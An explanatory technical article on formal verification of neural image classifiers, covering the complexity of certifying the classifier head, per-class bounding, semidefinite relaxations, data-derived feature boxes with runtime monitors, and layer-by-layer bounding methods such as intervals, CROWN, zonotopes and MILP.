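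Simplifying the network does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays hard when each ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, and also when the weights and biases take only three values, namely zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, using depth where the construction above uses width. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) covers a more general class of questions about ReLU networks, which are also NP-complete, by translating them into formulas of linear arithmetic.

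A linear head by itself can also be hard to check if the claim involves counting, as a top-*k* claim does. A 3SAT problem with *n* variables and *m* clauses can be encoded as a top-*k* claim over the box in which every feature lies between 0 and 1. Class *y* has the constant logit 0. Each variable gets two rival classes with logits −*z*_i and *z*_i − 1, which reach 0 only at *z*_i = 0 and *z*_i = 1 respectively. Each clause gets one rival with logit *s* − 1, where *s* is the sum of the clause's literals, counting *z*_i for a variable and 1 − *z*_i for its negation. At most *n* + *m* rivals can tie with or beat *y* at once, and that many do so exactly when *z* is a solution of the 3SAT problem. If ties count against *y*, checking whether it stays in the top *n* + *m* is therefore as hard as solving 3SAT. For a fixed *k* such as 5, the number of LPs is polynomial in the number of classes, though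 it may still be too large to be practical.

### One more bound for every rival

When the check includes the extractor, each additional class can add much more computation. A program can avoid this by pushing a box of images through the extractor once to get a box of features, which leaves only *d* multiply-adds per rival, but the box drops every relation between features. More precise methods keep those relations by working back from a margin towards the pixels, and they must repeat this for each margin.

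*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a method for general networks. At each layer, the method keeps a matrix with one row per output and one column per value in that layer. The first convolution of ResNet18 produces 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 values from a 224 by 224 image. For the lower bounds on one image, with nine margins as the outputs, the matrix at that layer has 7.2 million entries and takes 29 MB in single precision. With 999 margins, it takes 3.2 GB.

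More precise analysis requires more computation, even before accounting for the number of classes. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* gives the computation for interval analysis as proportional to *LN*² for *L* layers of *N* neurons each, and for DeepPoly, a more precise method that keeps linear relations, as proportional to *L*²*N*³. For five layers of 100 neurons each, the second expression is 500 times the first.

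For training, Xu and colleagues remove the extra rows with loss fusion, which treats the training loss as the network's only output. The matrix then has one row however many classes there are. This let them train with such bounds on image datasets of 200 and 1,000 classes, which earlier methods of this kind could not handle.

In principle, a single upper bound on the loss could also certify a class. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of *y*. If the loss stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, that probability stays above one half, so *y* must be the predicted class. However, this test fails to certify many true claims. For example, if *y* has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, *y* is the predicted class but the loss is 0.92.

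### Discarding rivals early

Most rival classes have logits far below the predicted class's, and a quick-to-compute bound can often rule them out. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) first computes a rough range for every logit. It discards a rival if its highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of the predicted class. It then sorts the remaining rivals by highest possible logit and passes them one at a time to an existing verifier, stopping at the first counterexample. Bounding the margins instead of the separate logits would discard at least as many rivals, for the reason given in the previous section.

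Wan and colleagues tested this on 100 images of handwritten digits with three verifiers, MipVerify (the tool by Tjeng and colleagues), DeepZ and Neurify. On the smallest network and at the smallest perturbation, MipVerify's time fell from 84.2 to 2.2 seconds, plus 0.15 seconds for sorting. At the largest perturbation it fell only from 1,217.5 to 1,210.8 seconds, because few rivals could be ruled out. With DeepZ and Neurify, the results ranged from 93% faster to 24% slower. Wan and colleagues suggest that the slowdowns may come from starting afresh for each rival. The order of the rivals also affected what Neurify could prove within its limit on refinement steps, and on the smallest network the sorted version certified up to five more images.

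Tjeng and colleagues found that verification time correlates with the number of rival labels they cannot eliminate and the number of undecided ReLUs, meaning those whose inputs may cross zero. Two of their networks have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for one and 136 seconds for the other. In the network that was faster to verify, they could eliminate 6.6 rival labels on average and 121 ReLUs were undecided, compared with 3.1 labels and 546 ReLUs in the slower one. Because both numbers differ between the networks, the comparison does not show how much of the difference in time is due to the rival labels.

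They also discard any rival class that can never beat some other rival, which is not safe for top-*k* claims because the weaker rival can still take up one of the *k* places.

Pruning doesn't speed up verification of the head alone over a box, because the exact formula takes no more computation than any test that might replace it. Over a polytope, pruning can help. A verifier can apply the closed formula to a box that contains the polytope, drop every rival whose bound is positive, and solve LPs for the others, and the check stays exact. The limits of the box should be supplied with the region, because computing them for 512 features takes 1,024 LPs, more than the check needs without pruning even with 1,000 classes.

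### All rivals in one semidefinite problem

Pruning still leaves one problem for each surviving rival. SDP_U, a method published in July 2026 for ReLU networks, merges them. It gives each rival *j* a selector β_j, makes the selectors add up to 1, and minimises

```
(logit of y)  −  sum over rivals j of β_j × (logit of j)
```

over the allowed images and the selectors together. The problem is quadratic because it multiplies selectors by logits. The big-M encoding in the previous section avoids such products but needs a suitable constant for each rival.

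The method's developers prove that the optimum of this problem equals the smallest of the optima of the per-class problems. For a fixed image, the expression is the margin over one rival if that rival's selector is 1, and an average of margins if several selectors are fractions. An average cannot be lower than the smallest margin in it. At (4, 2) in the running example, selecting B gives 2, selecting C gives 11, and half of each gives 6.5. The minimum over selectors is therefore always the margin over the strongest rival, even when the selectors can be fractions.

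Solving the quadratic problem exactly is as hard as verifying the network exactly, so SDP_U solves a semidefinite relaxation instead. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, collects the new variables in matrices, and requires each matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Matrices of true products always meet this requirement, but other matrices can too, so the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum. A positive relaxed minimum is therefore a certificate, but a negative one may result only from the relaxation, so the method is sound but not complete.

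The equality between the merged problem and the per-class problems does not hold in general after relaxation. Any feasible solution of a per-class relaxation is also feasible for the merged relaxation, with that rival's selector set to 1. If the constraints are otherwise the same, merging can therefore weaken the bound but never improve it.

The developers compared SDP_U with three methods that solve one semidefinite problem per rival. The networks 9x100 and 9x200 classify handwritten digits, and FCNNA classifies CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs in 100 classes. The table gives how many of the correctly classified images each method certified, and its mean time per image over all rivals.

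| Network | SDP_U | SDP_T | SDP_T,layer | SDP_T-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100 (10 classes) | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s | 41 of 96; 559 s | no count; 6,717 s (30 images) |
| 9x200 (10 classes) | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s | 56 of 100; 906 s | no count; 48,817 s (30 images) |
| FCNNA (100 classes) | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | no count; 92,776 s (1 image) | no count; 72,136 s (1 image) | solver failed |

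On 9x100, SDP_U certified fewer images than SDP_T and SDP_T,layer and took longer than both. On 9x200, it certified 15 more images than either, though SDP_T,layer was more than five times faster. Merging alone cannot explain the 15 extra images. The developers attribute them to additional constraints, called cuts. Because SDP_U had only one problem to solve, it could use 60% of the available cuts on this network, while SDP_T used 10%.

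SDP_U also removes more neurons than the other methods. If a ReLU's input is positive for every allowed image, the ReLU passes it through unchanged, so SDP_U substitutes the input's linear expression into the later layers. This creates products that the matrices do not contain, which SDP_U replaces with looser linear bounds. According to the developers, this reduced the number of certificates on 9x100 more for SDP_U than for the per-class methods. Removing these neurons also makes the timings harder to compare, because the versions of the other methods in the table don't do it, and adding it to SDP_T cut its time by more than half.

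On FCNNA the gap is too large for that to close. SDP_U took 35 minutes per image, whereas SDP_T,layer took 20 hours and SDP_T almost 26 hours for the one image on which the developers timed each of them. Neither of the slower methods has a certification rate to compare with SDP_U's 121 of 139. The network is also a poor classifier, since those 139 were the only images it got right out of the 1,000 the developers tried.

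### Linear or exponential growth

SDP_T,layer solves at most one problem per rival class, so going from 10 to 100 classes raises the maximum number of problems from 9 to 99. If each problem takes about as long as before, the maximum running time grows 11-fold. The developers write that running time grows exponentially with the number of classes, but nothing in the method suggests this.

Dividing the times in the table by the number of rivals gives the following averages:

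| Network | Rivals | SDP_T, seconds per rival | SDP_T,layer, seconds per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100 | 9 | 411 | 62 |
| 9x200 | 9 | 1,354 | 101 |
| FCNNA | 99 | 937 | 729 |

For SDP_T, the average time per rival with 100 classes lies between the two averages for ten classes, as expected if total time grows linearly with the number of rivals. For SDP_T,layer, it is 7 to 12 times higher than on the digit networks, so total time grew faster than the number of rivals. But FCNNA is a different network with different inputs, which could make each problem slower to solve regardless of the number of classes. The averages are rough because a method may stop before trying every rival, and the FCNNA times come from a single image.

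To vary the number of classes more directly, the developers combined three datasets of characters and clothing into one with 67 classes and trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and all 67 of them. They report that SDP_T's time increased greatly while SDP_U's stayed stable. From 5 to 67 classes, the number of rivals grows from 4 to 66, so linear growth alone would make SDP_T 16.5 times slower. The large increase is therefore not evidence of exponential growth, though it is still a good reason to merge the rivals.

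SDP_U should also eventually need more computation as the number of classes grows, because its last matrix has a row and a column for each rival. If the two layers that this matrix covers have 200 neurons each, it has 401 rows without any rivals, 500 with 99 rivals and 1,400 with 999. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes would then increase the number of entries from 250,000 to almost two million. The developers did not test more than 100 classes.

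Adding classes also makes the claim harder to prove. The certified margin is the minimum over all rival classes, so a new rival can lower it but not raise it. Even with an exact check of the head, each added class may shrink the largest region the check can certify, though it adds little computation.

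## Choosing a feature region from data

When a feature extractor is too large to analyse, a developer can run it on a few thousand images, draw a region around the resulting feature vectors, and verify the head over that region. This works for any architecture, but the region is based only on those images, so the features of a new image may fall outside it.

### Boxes around recorded features

The usual choice is a min–max box, which limits each feature to the range between its smallest and largest recorded values. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, note that building one takes time proportional to the number of vectors times the number of features. Testing whether a new vector lies inside takes two comparisons per feature. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses boxes rather than more flexible shapes, partly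 because they need little memory and are fast to build and query.

The developer also has to decide which images to use. Mangal and colleagues began with one box per class, built from every image that the classifier assigns to that class. This uses the most data and gives the largest box. A new image is more likely to fall inside a larger box, but the box is also more likely to contain a point that violates the property being verified. A single odd image, such as a ship that the classifier mistook for a truck, can stretch the box.

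They then left out the misclassified images. This can only shrink the box, so every certificate for the old box remains valid, and new ones may become possible. But the developer needs correct labels, and the box may exclude the features of the very images that the classifier gets wrong.

Correctly classified trucks seen from the front and from the side may produce different features, and one box around both would also contain every mixture of the two. Mangal and colleagues therefore also tried one box per neuron-activation pattern, a list of conditions on neurons shared by a group of images. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) extracted such patterns from whether each neuron is on (positive) or off. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version in which the conditions can also be thresholds, such as "neuron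 2 is at most 5.02". A program records the activations for many images, trains a decision tree to predict the class from them, and keeps the paths through the tree that have no exceptions in the training data.

One such pattern, for the digit 2 in a classifier of handwritten digits, covered 917 training images, about 16% of the 2s that the classifier got right. It had no exceptions in the training data, but 5% of the held-out images that matched it were either misclassified or not 2s.

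The running example shows the tradeoff in using smaller boxes. Suppose six images produce the feature vectors (2, 0), (3, 1), (3.5, 1.5), (4.5, 2.5), (5, 3) and (6, 4). The head predicts A for all six, with a margin of 2 over B.

| Region | Smallest margin of A over B | Contains (4, 2)? |
|---|---|---|
| One box around all six | −2 | Yes |
| Two boxes, around the first three and the last three | 0.5 in each | No |
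| One box, plus the recorded range of *z*₁ − *z*₂ | 2 | Yes |

The single box fails because it contains (2, 4). Both small boxes pass, but a new image with features (4, 2) falls in the gap between them. The head classifies that image as A with the same margin as the others. Recording how the features relate solves both problems here.

Cheng and colleagues did something similar for Audi's driving network. They found that minimum and maximum values alone were often too coarse to prove anything useful, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in its layer. For 512 features, this adds 1,022 inequalities to the box's 1,024, and checking the head then requires linear programs instead of the closed formula. But the order of ResNet18's features has no meaning, so the strongest relations may well be between features that are not neighbours.

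Another way to keep the relations is to use an ellipsoid. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give an example of a vector whose features all lie within their usual ranges even though the combination is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance detects such cases by measuring each direction in units of how widely the recorded vectors spread along it. All vectors within distance *r* of the mean form an ellipsoid, and rescaling the directions turns it into a Euclidean ball. The ball formula then gives the exact smallest margin:

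```
(average margin)  −  r × (standard deviation of the margin)
```

Both quantities are computed from the recorded vectors. In the example, every recorded margin over B is 2, so the standard deviation is 0 and the smallest margin is 2 for any *r*. In general, the distance is well defined only if there are more recorded vectors than features.

### Concepts in a ResNet18 classifier

Mangal and colleagues built their boxes to find out whether a classifier predicts classes for sensible reasons. They used RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as *wheels*, *ears* and *metallic*. The classifier is a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with its head then tuned on RIVAL10. It classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly.

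The head has no output for wheels or ears, so they took these concepts from CLIP. CLIP's text encoder turns captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object" into vectors, and the average over many captions gives one vector per concept. To compare ResNet18's features *z* with these vectors, they used an affine map into CLIP's feature space, *g* = *Mz* + *s*, proposed by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They fitted *M* and *s* by gradient descent to bring the mapped features of the training images as close as possible to CLIP's own features for the same images. On test images the map had an R² of 0.786, meaning it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's features.

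A concept counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant concepts, and pairing each with the 12 irrelevant ones gives 72 predicates. For example, "*wheels* outweighs *ears*" is true if *g* has a higher cosine similarity to *wheels* than to *ears*. The ten classes together give 522 predicates. Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only those that held on more than 95% of the training images.

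A typical specification is "if the head predicts truck, *wheels* outweighs *ears*". To look for a counterexample, they solved the following problem, where *t* is a concept's text vector scaled to length 1:

```
maximise     g·(t_ears − t_wheels)
subject to   l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i                            for every feature i
             (w_truck − w_j)·z + b_truck − b_j ≥ 0      for the nine rivals j
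             g = M z + s
```

The constraints keep *z* inside the box, require truck to be the predicted class, and define the mapped features. A positive maximum gives a counterexample, and its size indicates how badly the specification fails, although it also grows with the length of *g*. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is an LP. Mangal and colleagues used SCIP, a solver that can also handle integer variables, and each specification took at most a few seconds.

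Certifying the class itself uses the same box but drops the concepts, and it requires proving the truck inequalities instead of assuming them. Each of the nine margins must then have a positive minimum over the box, which the closed formula computes. If the head predicts ship for some vector in the truck box, the concept check ignores that vector, but it is a counterexample to the class certificate. The published concept results therefore don't show whether the head predicts truck throughout any of these boxes. A class certificate also doesn't depend on CLIP or on the accuracy of the map.

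For the truck and car classes, Mangal and colleagues found that many specifications failed over the box around the features of all images that the classifier assigned to the class. The violations were smaller for every specification when the box was built from only the correctly classified images, and smaller again in the boxes for activation patterns (11 for truck and 10 for car). Different pattern boxes satisfied different specifications. Two of the truck pattern boxes and one of the car pattern boxes had no violations, but each of these three contained the features of just one image.

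The box around the correctly classified images lies inside the box around all the images, so the largest violation in the first can't exceed the largest in the second. This would be true even if images had been left out at random. It is a simpler explanation for the smaller violations than their reason for expecting them, which was that a model is more likely to rely on the right concepts when its answer is right.

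A proof over a box containing one vector is only an evaluation at that vector, so a successful proof means little until one knows the size of the region. Such boxes can easily arise, since a decision tree may put a single training image in its own leaf. *Prophecy* also produces them when its solver cannot prove a property over a pattern's whole box. It shrinks the box to the features of one image and then shrinks the set of allowed inputs to that image, where the proof is bound to succeed.

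The same study also tested CLIP as a classifier, with boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the average feature vector of a class. The solver found counterexamples in every case, and the typical violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. To test whether the boxes represented real images, Mangal and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures from the average vector for cars, which had recognisable car parts. These pictures are evidence only about the centre of the box. If the 512 features were independent and normally distributed, roughly one image in 20 billion would have all its features within two standard deviations of the average. Real features are correlated, which raises that share, but the boxes may still contain very few real images.

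### The reduction theorem and its limits

A claim about the predicted class holds for a set of images *X* exactly when it holds for the head on φ(*X*), the feature vectors that the extractor produces from *X*. The reduction theorem extends this equivalence to every specification in the study's formal language, including those about concepts.

The proof starts with the simplest specifications. The predicted class depends on the image only through its feature vector. So does whether *wheels* outweighs *ears*, because the map takes the features as input. Negating such statements or combining them with "and" or "or" gives statements that also depend only on the feature vector. Every specification in the language is built this way, so it is true of an image exactly when it is true of the image's feature vector. As the image ranges over *X*, its feature vector ranges over φ(*X*), which proves the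 theorem in both directions.

This proof does not require a linear head, and the network can be split at any layer. However, the theorem applies to φ(*X*), while the experiments use a box in feature space. Suppose *X* contains all photographs that the classifier might label as trucks. A counterexample in the box may be spurious, meaning that no photograph in *X* has those features. The box may also miss the features of some new photograph, so a proof over the box may not hold for all of *X*. Bounding each layer of the extractor can give a box that provably contains φ(*X*), and then only spurious counterexamples would remain a problem.

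A proof over the box applies to every image whose feature vector falls inside it. Nobody can describe this set of images in terms of pixels, but one can easily check whether a given image belongs to it by running the extractor and comparing the 512 feature values with their limits.

Specifications about concepts are also only as good as the map to CLIP. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 classifies as a ship. CLIP classifies it correctly from its own features, but as a ship from ResNet18's mapped features. A proof about the mapped features may therefore not hold for CLIP's own features.

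### How many new images fall outside

Counting gives an estimate of how often new images fall outside a min–max box. Suppose the developer recorded *n* images of a class and a new one comes from the same source. For any one feature, each of the *n* + 1 images is equally likely to have the largest value, and equally likely to have the smallest, so the new image falls outside the recorded range with probability at most 2/(*n* + 1). Over *d* features, the expected number of features outside their ranges is at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1).

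RIVAL10 has about 21,000 training images, or about 2,100 per class:

| Images used for the box | Expected features outside, out of 512 (at most) |
|---|---|
| 2,100 (a whole class) | 0.49 |
| 191 (a class split evenly into 11 boxes) | 5.3 |
| 1 | 512 |

If the features were independent and the expected numbers of out-of-range features were as high as in the table, about 39% of new images would fall outside the whole-class box in at least one feature, and more than 99% would fall outside the box built from 191 images. Correlation lowers these shares because an unusual image tends to have several unusual features. A developer would need about 102,000 images per class to reduce the expected number of out-of-range features to 0.01.

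This estimate also assumes that the recorded images are typical of new ones. The extractor was trained on ImageNet, the source of RIVAL10's photographs, so its features for unfamiliar photographs may be more spread out.

Regions large enough to contain most images have the opposite problem. An accurate classifier can fail certification over such a region because the region includes extreme combinations of features that almost never occur, and the head check has to cover all of them. For example, with 512 normally distributed features, about half of all images lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 22.6 (the square root of 512) from the mean. By the ellipsoid formula, certifying truck over ship in that ellipsoid requires the average margin to exceed 22.6 times its standard deviation. With an average margin of only three standard deviations, the head would still score truck above ship on 99.9%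 of these images.

### Checking the region while the classifier runs

Cheng and colleagues use the monitor from the first section to detect images whose features fall outside the region. For example, if a neuron's recorded values run from −0.1 to 0.6, the monitor raises a warning when a new value is outside that range.

They tested this on data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They trained a small extra network to recognise right-hand bends from the features in a late layer. A MILP solver then searched the region for a vector for which the extra network detects a right-hand bend while the driving network steers far to the left. It found none, which proves the property for every image that passes the monitor, provided the extra network recognises all right-hand bends. They could not prove the stronger property that the driving network never steers straight ahead in such a bend, and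 suspect that the problem lies in the driving network itself. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the extra network did little better than chance, probably because the late layers discard information that steering doesn't require.

A class certificate is useful alongside a monitor because the developer has it before deployment. A car maker, for example, wants to know before the car drives that no accepted image can make it steer the wrong way, because discovering otherwise on the road would be too late. It then only has to plan for the images that the monitor rejects. The certificate adds nothing about an individual image once the monitor has its feature vector, because the ten-class head then needs only 5,120 multiplications to compute the logits, which give the predicted class directly.

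Henzinger and colleagues developed a monitor of this kind to detect images of unknown classes, but they did not prove anything about the classifier head. They record the features of correctly classified training images, group each class's features with a standard clustering algorithm, and put a box around each group. The monitor accepts the prediction for a new image only if the image's features lie in one of the predicted class's boxes. This check takes less than a millisecond per image, even when it covers several layers.

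*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier monitor that stores on/off patterns instead of boxes. When Henzinger and colleagues tried this monitor, it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. On/off patterns would also give little information about ResNet18's final features, since each feature is an average of 49 ReLU outputs and is zero only if all 49 are zero.

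The box monitor never rejects an image that helped build its boxes, so its false alarms on familiar classes come from too little data. By the counting argument, this should matter more for German traffic signs than for handwritten digits. The digits have 6,000 images per class and 40 neurons in the last hidden layer, so at most 0.013 neurons per image should be out of range on average. For the traffic signs, with about 900 images per class and 84 neurons, the limit is 0.18. Henzinger and colleagues did find that the traffic signs had too few images, and they enlarged those boxes by 10%. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, an enlargement factor of 0.09 was enough to eliminate false alarms.

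Enlarging a box makes it harder to certify. In the running example, each of the two small boxes has a margin of 2 over B at its centre and loses 1.5 of that margin at its worst corner. Growing the boxes by 10% raises the loss to 1.65, and both still pass. To include (4, 2), they would have to grow by two-thirds, which would raise the loss to 2.5, more than the margin, and both would fail. A developer should therefore use held-out images to set the size of the box before certifying it, and certify the same box that the monitor checks.

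A misclassified image that passes the monitor is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm is visible. A certificate can't prevent such misclassifications. Henzinger and colleagues stress that a vector inside a class's box need not belong to that class. An attacker may be able to exploit this by changing an image's pixels until its features look like those of another class.

A 2025 follow-up to the concept study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, suggests that such attacks work mainly through the extractor, in which case a certificate for the head is of little help. It used the same ResNet18 and an attack called PGD, which changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The classifier misclassified every attacked image. The researchers then had CLIP classify each image twice, once from CLIP's own features and once from ResNet18's mapped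 features. They attributed an error to the extractor if the two answers differed, which happened for 93% of the errors. Of the ordinary mistakes, they attributed 61 to the extractor and 84 to the head.

The follow-up also introduces a monitor based on concepts. For each image, it compares all 18 concepts with one another and records the results in a grid of zeros and ones. It then measures whether this grid is more similar to a typical grid for normal images with the same predicted class or to one for attacked images. The researchers built the typical grids from three-quarters of the test images and evaluated the monitor on the rest, with these results:

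| Attack | Attacked images detected | Normal images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB, limit on each pixel | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| FGSM, limit on each pixel | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| PGD, limit on Euclidean length | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Mixture of these | 63.1% | 15.3% |

The low rate for the Euclidean attack is less of a concern because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. In every row, the monitor had already been given examples of the attack, so the table does not show how well it would detect a new one. The monitor also cannot replace the box check, because an image with a normal concept grid may still have features outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

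The figures for ordinary misclassifications are hard to interpret. The monitor caught between 50% and 100% of them in each class, but the paper's overall figure is 16.3%, lower than for any single class, and the introduction gives about 80%. Only 163 test images were misclassified, and the evaluation used a quarter of them, or about four per class. False alarm rates ranged from 4% for correctly classified birds to 92% for correctly classified horses and similar animals, with an overall figure of 4.9%.

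Even on the more favourable reading, only about one warning in ten would be for a misclassified image. Out of 1,000 images, ResNet18 misclassifies about 33. At the average of the ten classes' rates, the monitor would catch 24 of these and also flag about 270 correctly classified images. With the paper's overall figures, it would catch 5 and wrongly flag 47.

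## Carrying the result back to images by bounding each layer

A region drawn around recorded features may not contain the features of a new image. To get a region that provably contains φ(*X*), a verifier can start from the set *X* of allowed images, usually a box of pixel values around one photograph, and work through the layers in order. For each layer, it computes a set that contains every output the layer can produce from inputs in the previous set. The set computed for the last layer before the head therefore contains φ(*X*), and the verifier uses it as the feature region *S* in the head check.

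The methods differ in how they describe the sets. A description that records how neurons vary together gives a tighter region but takes longer to compute.

### Intervals

The simplest description gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. For an affine layer, the centre of each output interval is the layer's output at the centres of the input intervals, and its half-width is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU replaces negative limits with zero. The result at the features is a box, so the head can be checked with the closed formula.

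Interval bounds let each neuron vary independently, but neurons are rarely independent. Suppose the extractor in the running example maps the allowed images to *z* = (4 + *t*, 2 + *t*), with *t* between −1.2 and 1.2. A's margin over B is then always 2, and its margin over C is at least 3 × 2.8 − 1 = 7.4, so the head predicts A for every allowed image. The box enclosing these vectors is the earlier box of radius 1.2 around (4, 2). In that box, A's smallest margin over B is −0.4, at (2.8, 3.2). This is a spurious counterexample because no allowed image produces that vector, which would require *t* = −1.2 for the first feature and *t* = 1.2 for the second.

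So even an exact check of the head fails to certify a true claim about the images, because the box leaves out the relation between the features. Bounding a deep extractor layer by layer discards such relations at every layer, and the intervals usually become much too wide.

### Keeping the relation between features

The CROWN family of methods, started by Zhang and colleagues, bounds each neuron's value between two linear functions of the pixels. In the example these functions are exact, and *t* cancels, so the margin is (4 + *t*) − (2 + *t*) = 2.

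The functions stop being exact at ReLUs. If the input *x* of a ReLU lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the output lies below the line from (*l*, 0) to (*u*, *u*) and above the line α*x*, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound, so a variant called α-CROWN can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound and stop at any time.

To bound a margin, the verifier starts from the head's weight differences and works back towards the pixels. At each ReLU it substitutes the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. This produces one linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the pixel box again has a closed formula, so the head check needs no LP. With the same lines, this bound is at least as tight as one found by bounding each feature first and then combining the bounds, for the same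 reason that it helps to subtract logits before bounding them.

A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Its points are the centre plus each generator multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example the centre is (4, 2) and the only generator is (1.2, 1.2). As Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, an affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. The smallest margin over a zonotope is

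```
(margin at the centre)  −  sum over generators g of |v·g|
```

where *v* is the weight difference. For B, *v*·*g* = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the margin is 2. An undecided ReLU, whose input may cross zero, bends the set in a way that no zonotope can follow. The method encloses the bend in a slanted strip and adds one generator for the strip's half-height.

Star sets generalise zonotopes by allowing any linear inequalities on the coefficients. They can therefore enclose an undecided ReLU more tightly, using the triangle where the output is at least 0, at least the input, and at most the upper line. Checking the head over a star set means solving an LP for each rival, with the coefficients as variables. The verifiers nnenum and NNV are built on star sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

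### An extractor with one undecided ReLU

A tiny extractor, adapted from a worked example by Athavale and colleagues, shows how much each method loses at a ReLU. It has two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and computes

```
z1 = x1 + x2 + 0.4
z2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
```

The head is the one from the running example. A's margin over C is 3*z*₁ − 1, which is at least 0.2 for every image. A's margin over B is *z*₁ − *z*₂, which equals 2*x*₂ + 0.4 if *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.4 otherwise, so it is at least 0.4. Both margins are always positive, so the head predicts A for every image.

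The last two columns of the table show each method's lower bound on the margin of A over B. With intervals, *z*₁ is at least 0.4 and *z*₂ is at most 1, so the bound is −0.6. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so with linear bounds *z*₂ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this shows that the margin is at least 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.1, whose minimum is −0.1. Zonotopes and star sets give the same value.

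| Method | Head check | *z* = (4 + *t*, 2 + *t*) | One undecided ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Closed formula | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Linear bounds | Closed formula | 2 | −0.1 |
| Zonotope | Closed formula | 2 | −0.1 |
| Star set with triangles | One LP per rival | 2 | −0.1 |
| True minimum | | 2 | 0.4 |

The zonotope figure assumes the narrowest possible strip. Athavale and colleagues use a strip twice as high in their worked example, where the network's output is the sum of the two neurons, without the 0.4. They bound this output between 0 and 3, which is no tighter than the interval bounds. The narrowest strip bounds it between 0 and 2.5, and the true range is 0 to 2.

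### Telling a spurious counterexample from a real one

When a check that keeps the pixels as variables fails, it also returns an image. For the tiny extractor, the LP reaches a margin of −0.1 for A over B at the pixels (0, 0) with the features (0.4, 0.5). Running the extractor on those pixels gives the features (0.4, 0), where A scores 0.4 higher than B, so the counterexample is spurious. If the head had predicted another class for that image, the image would have refuted the claim, even if its features differed from the LP's.

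A check over a plain box returns only a feature vector *z*\*. Any misclassified image in *X* refutes the claim, so searching *X* for the image with the smallest margin is more direct than searching for one that produces *z*\*. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the margin and then moves them back within their limits. If PGD finds no misclassified image, some image in *X* may still produce *z*\*.

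The verifier then has to tighten the region. Excluding only *z*\* achieves almost nothing, because vectors right beside it can also have negative margins. In the shared-variation example, (2.81, 3.19) is one of these. As before, adding the constraint *z*₁ − *z*₂ = 2 removes all such vectors.

Splitting the range of *t* in two also works. When *t* runs from −1.2 to 0, the first feature lies between 2.8 and 4 and the second between 0.8 and 2. The smallest margin of A over B in this box is 0.8. It is also 0.8 when *t* runs from 0 to 1.2. Together the two boxes cover every allowed image, so intervals with a single split are enough to certify A.

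### Exact methods for the whole classifier

Tjeng and colleagues avoid over-approximation by encoding each undecided ReLU exactly in a MILP. For a ReLU with input *x* between *l* and *u* and output *y*, the constraints are

```
y ≥ 0,    y ≥ x,    y ≤ u·a,    y ≤ x − l(1 − a),    a = 0 or 1
```

The constraints force *y* = *x* and *x* ≥ 0 if *a* = 1, and *y* = 0 and *x* ≤ 0 if *a* = 0. If *a* may take fractional values, they describe the triangle used by star sets. Adding the head's constraints gives one MILP for the whole classifier. In exact arithmetic, any solution contains an image and the features the network computes from it, so there are no spurious counterexamples.

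The MILP needs the limits *l* and *u* for every ReLU, and tighter limits leave fewer ReLUs undecided. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits with intervals, then solve LPs only for the neurons that remain undecided. On a classifier of handwritten digits whose pixels could change by 0.1, this method took 3.5 seconds per image. Using LPs for every neuron from the start raised the time to 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits for all possible images, instead of only those near the original image, raised it to 58 seconds, and the solver explored about 650 cases per image instead of 2.

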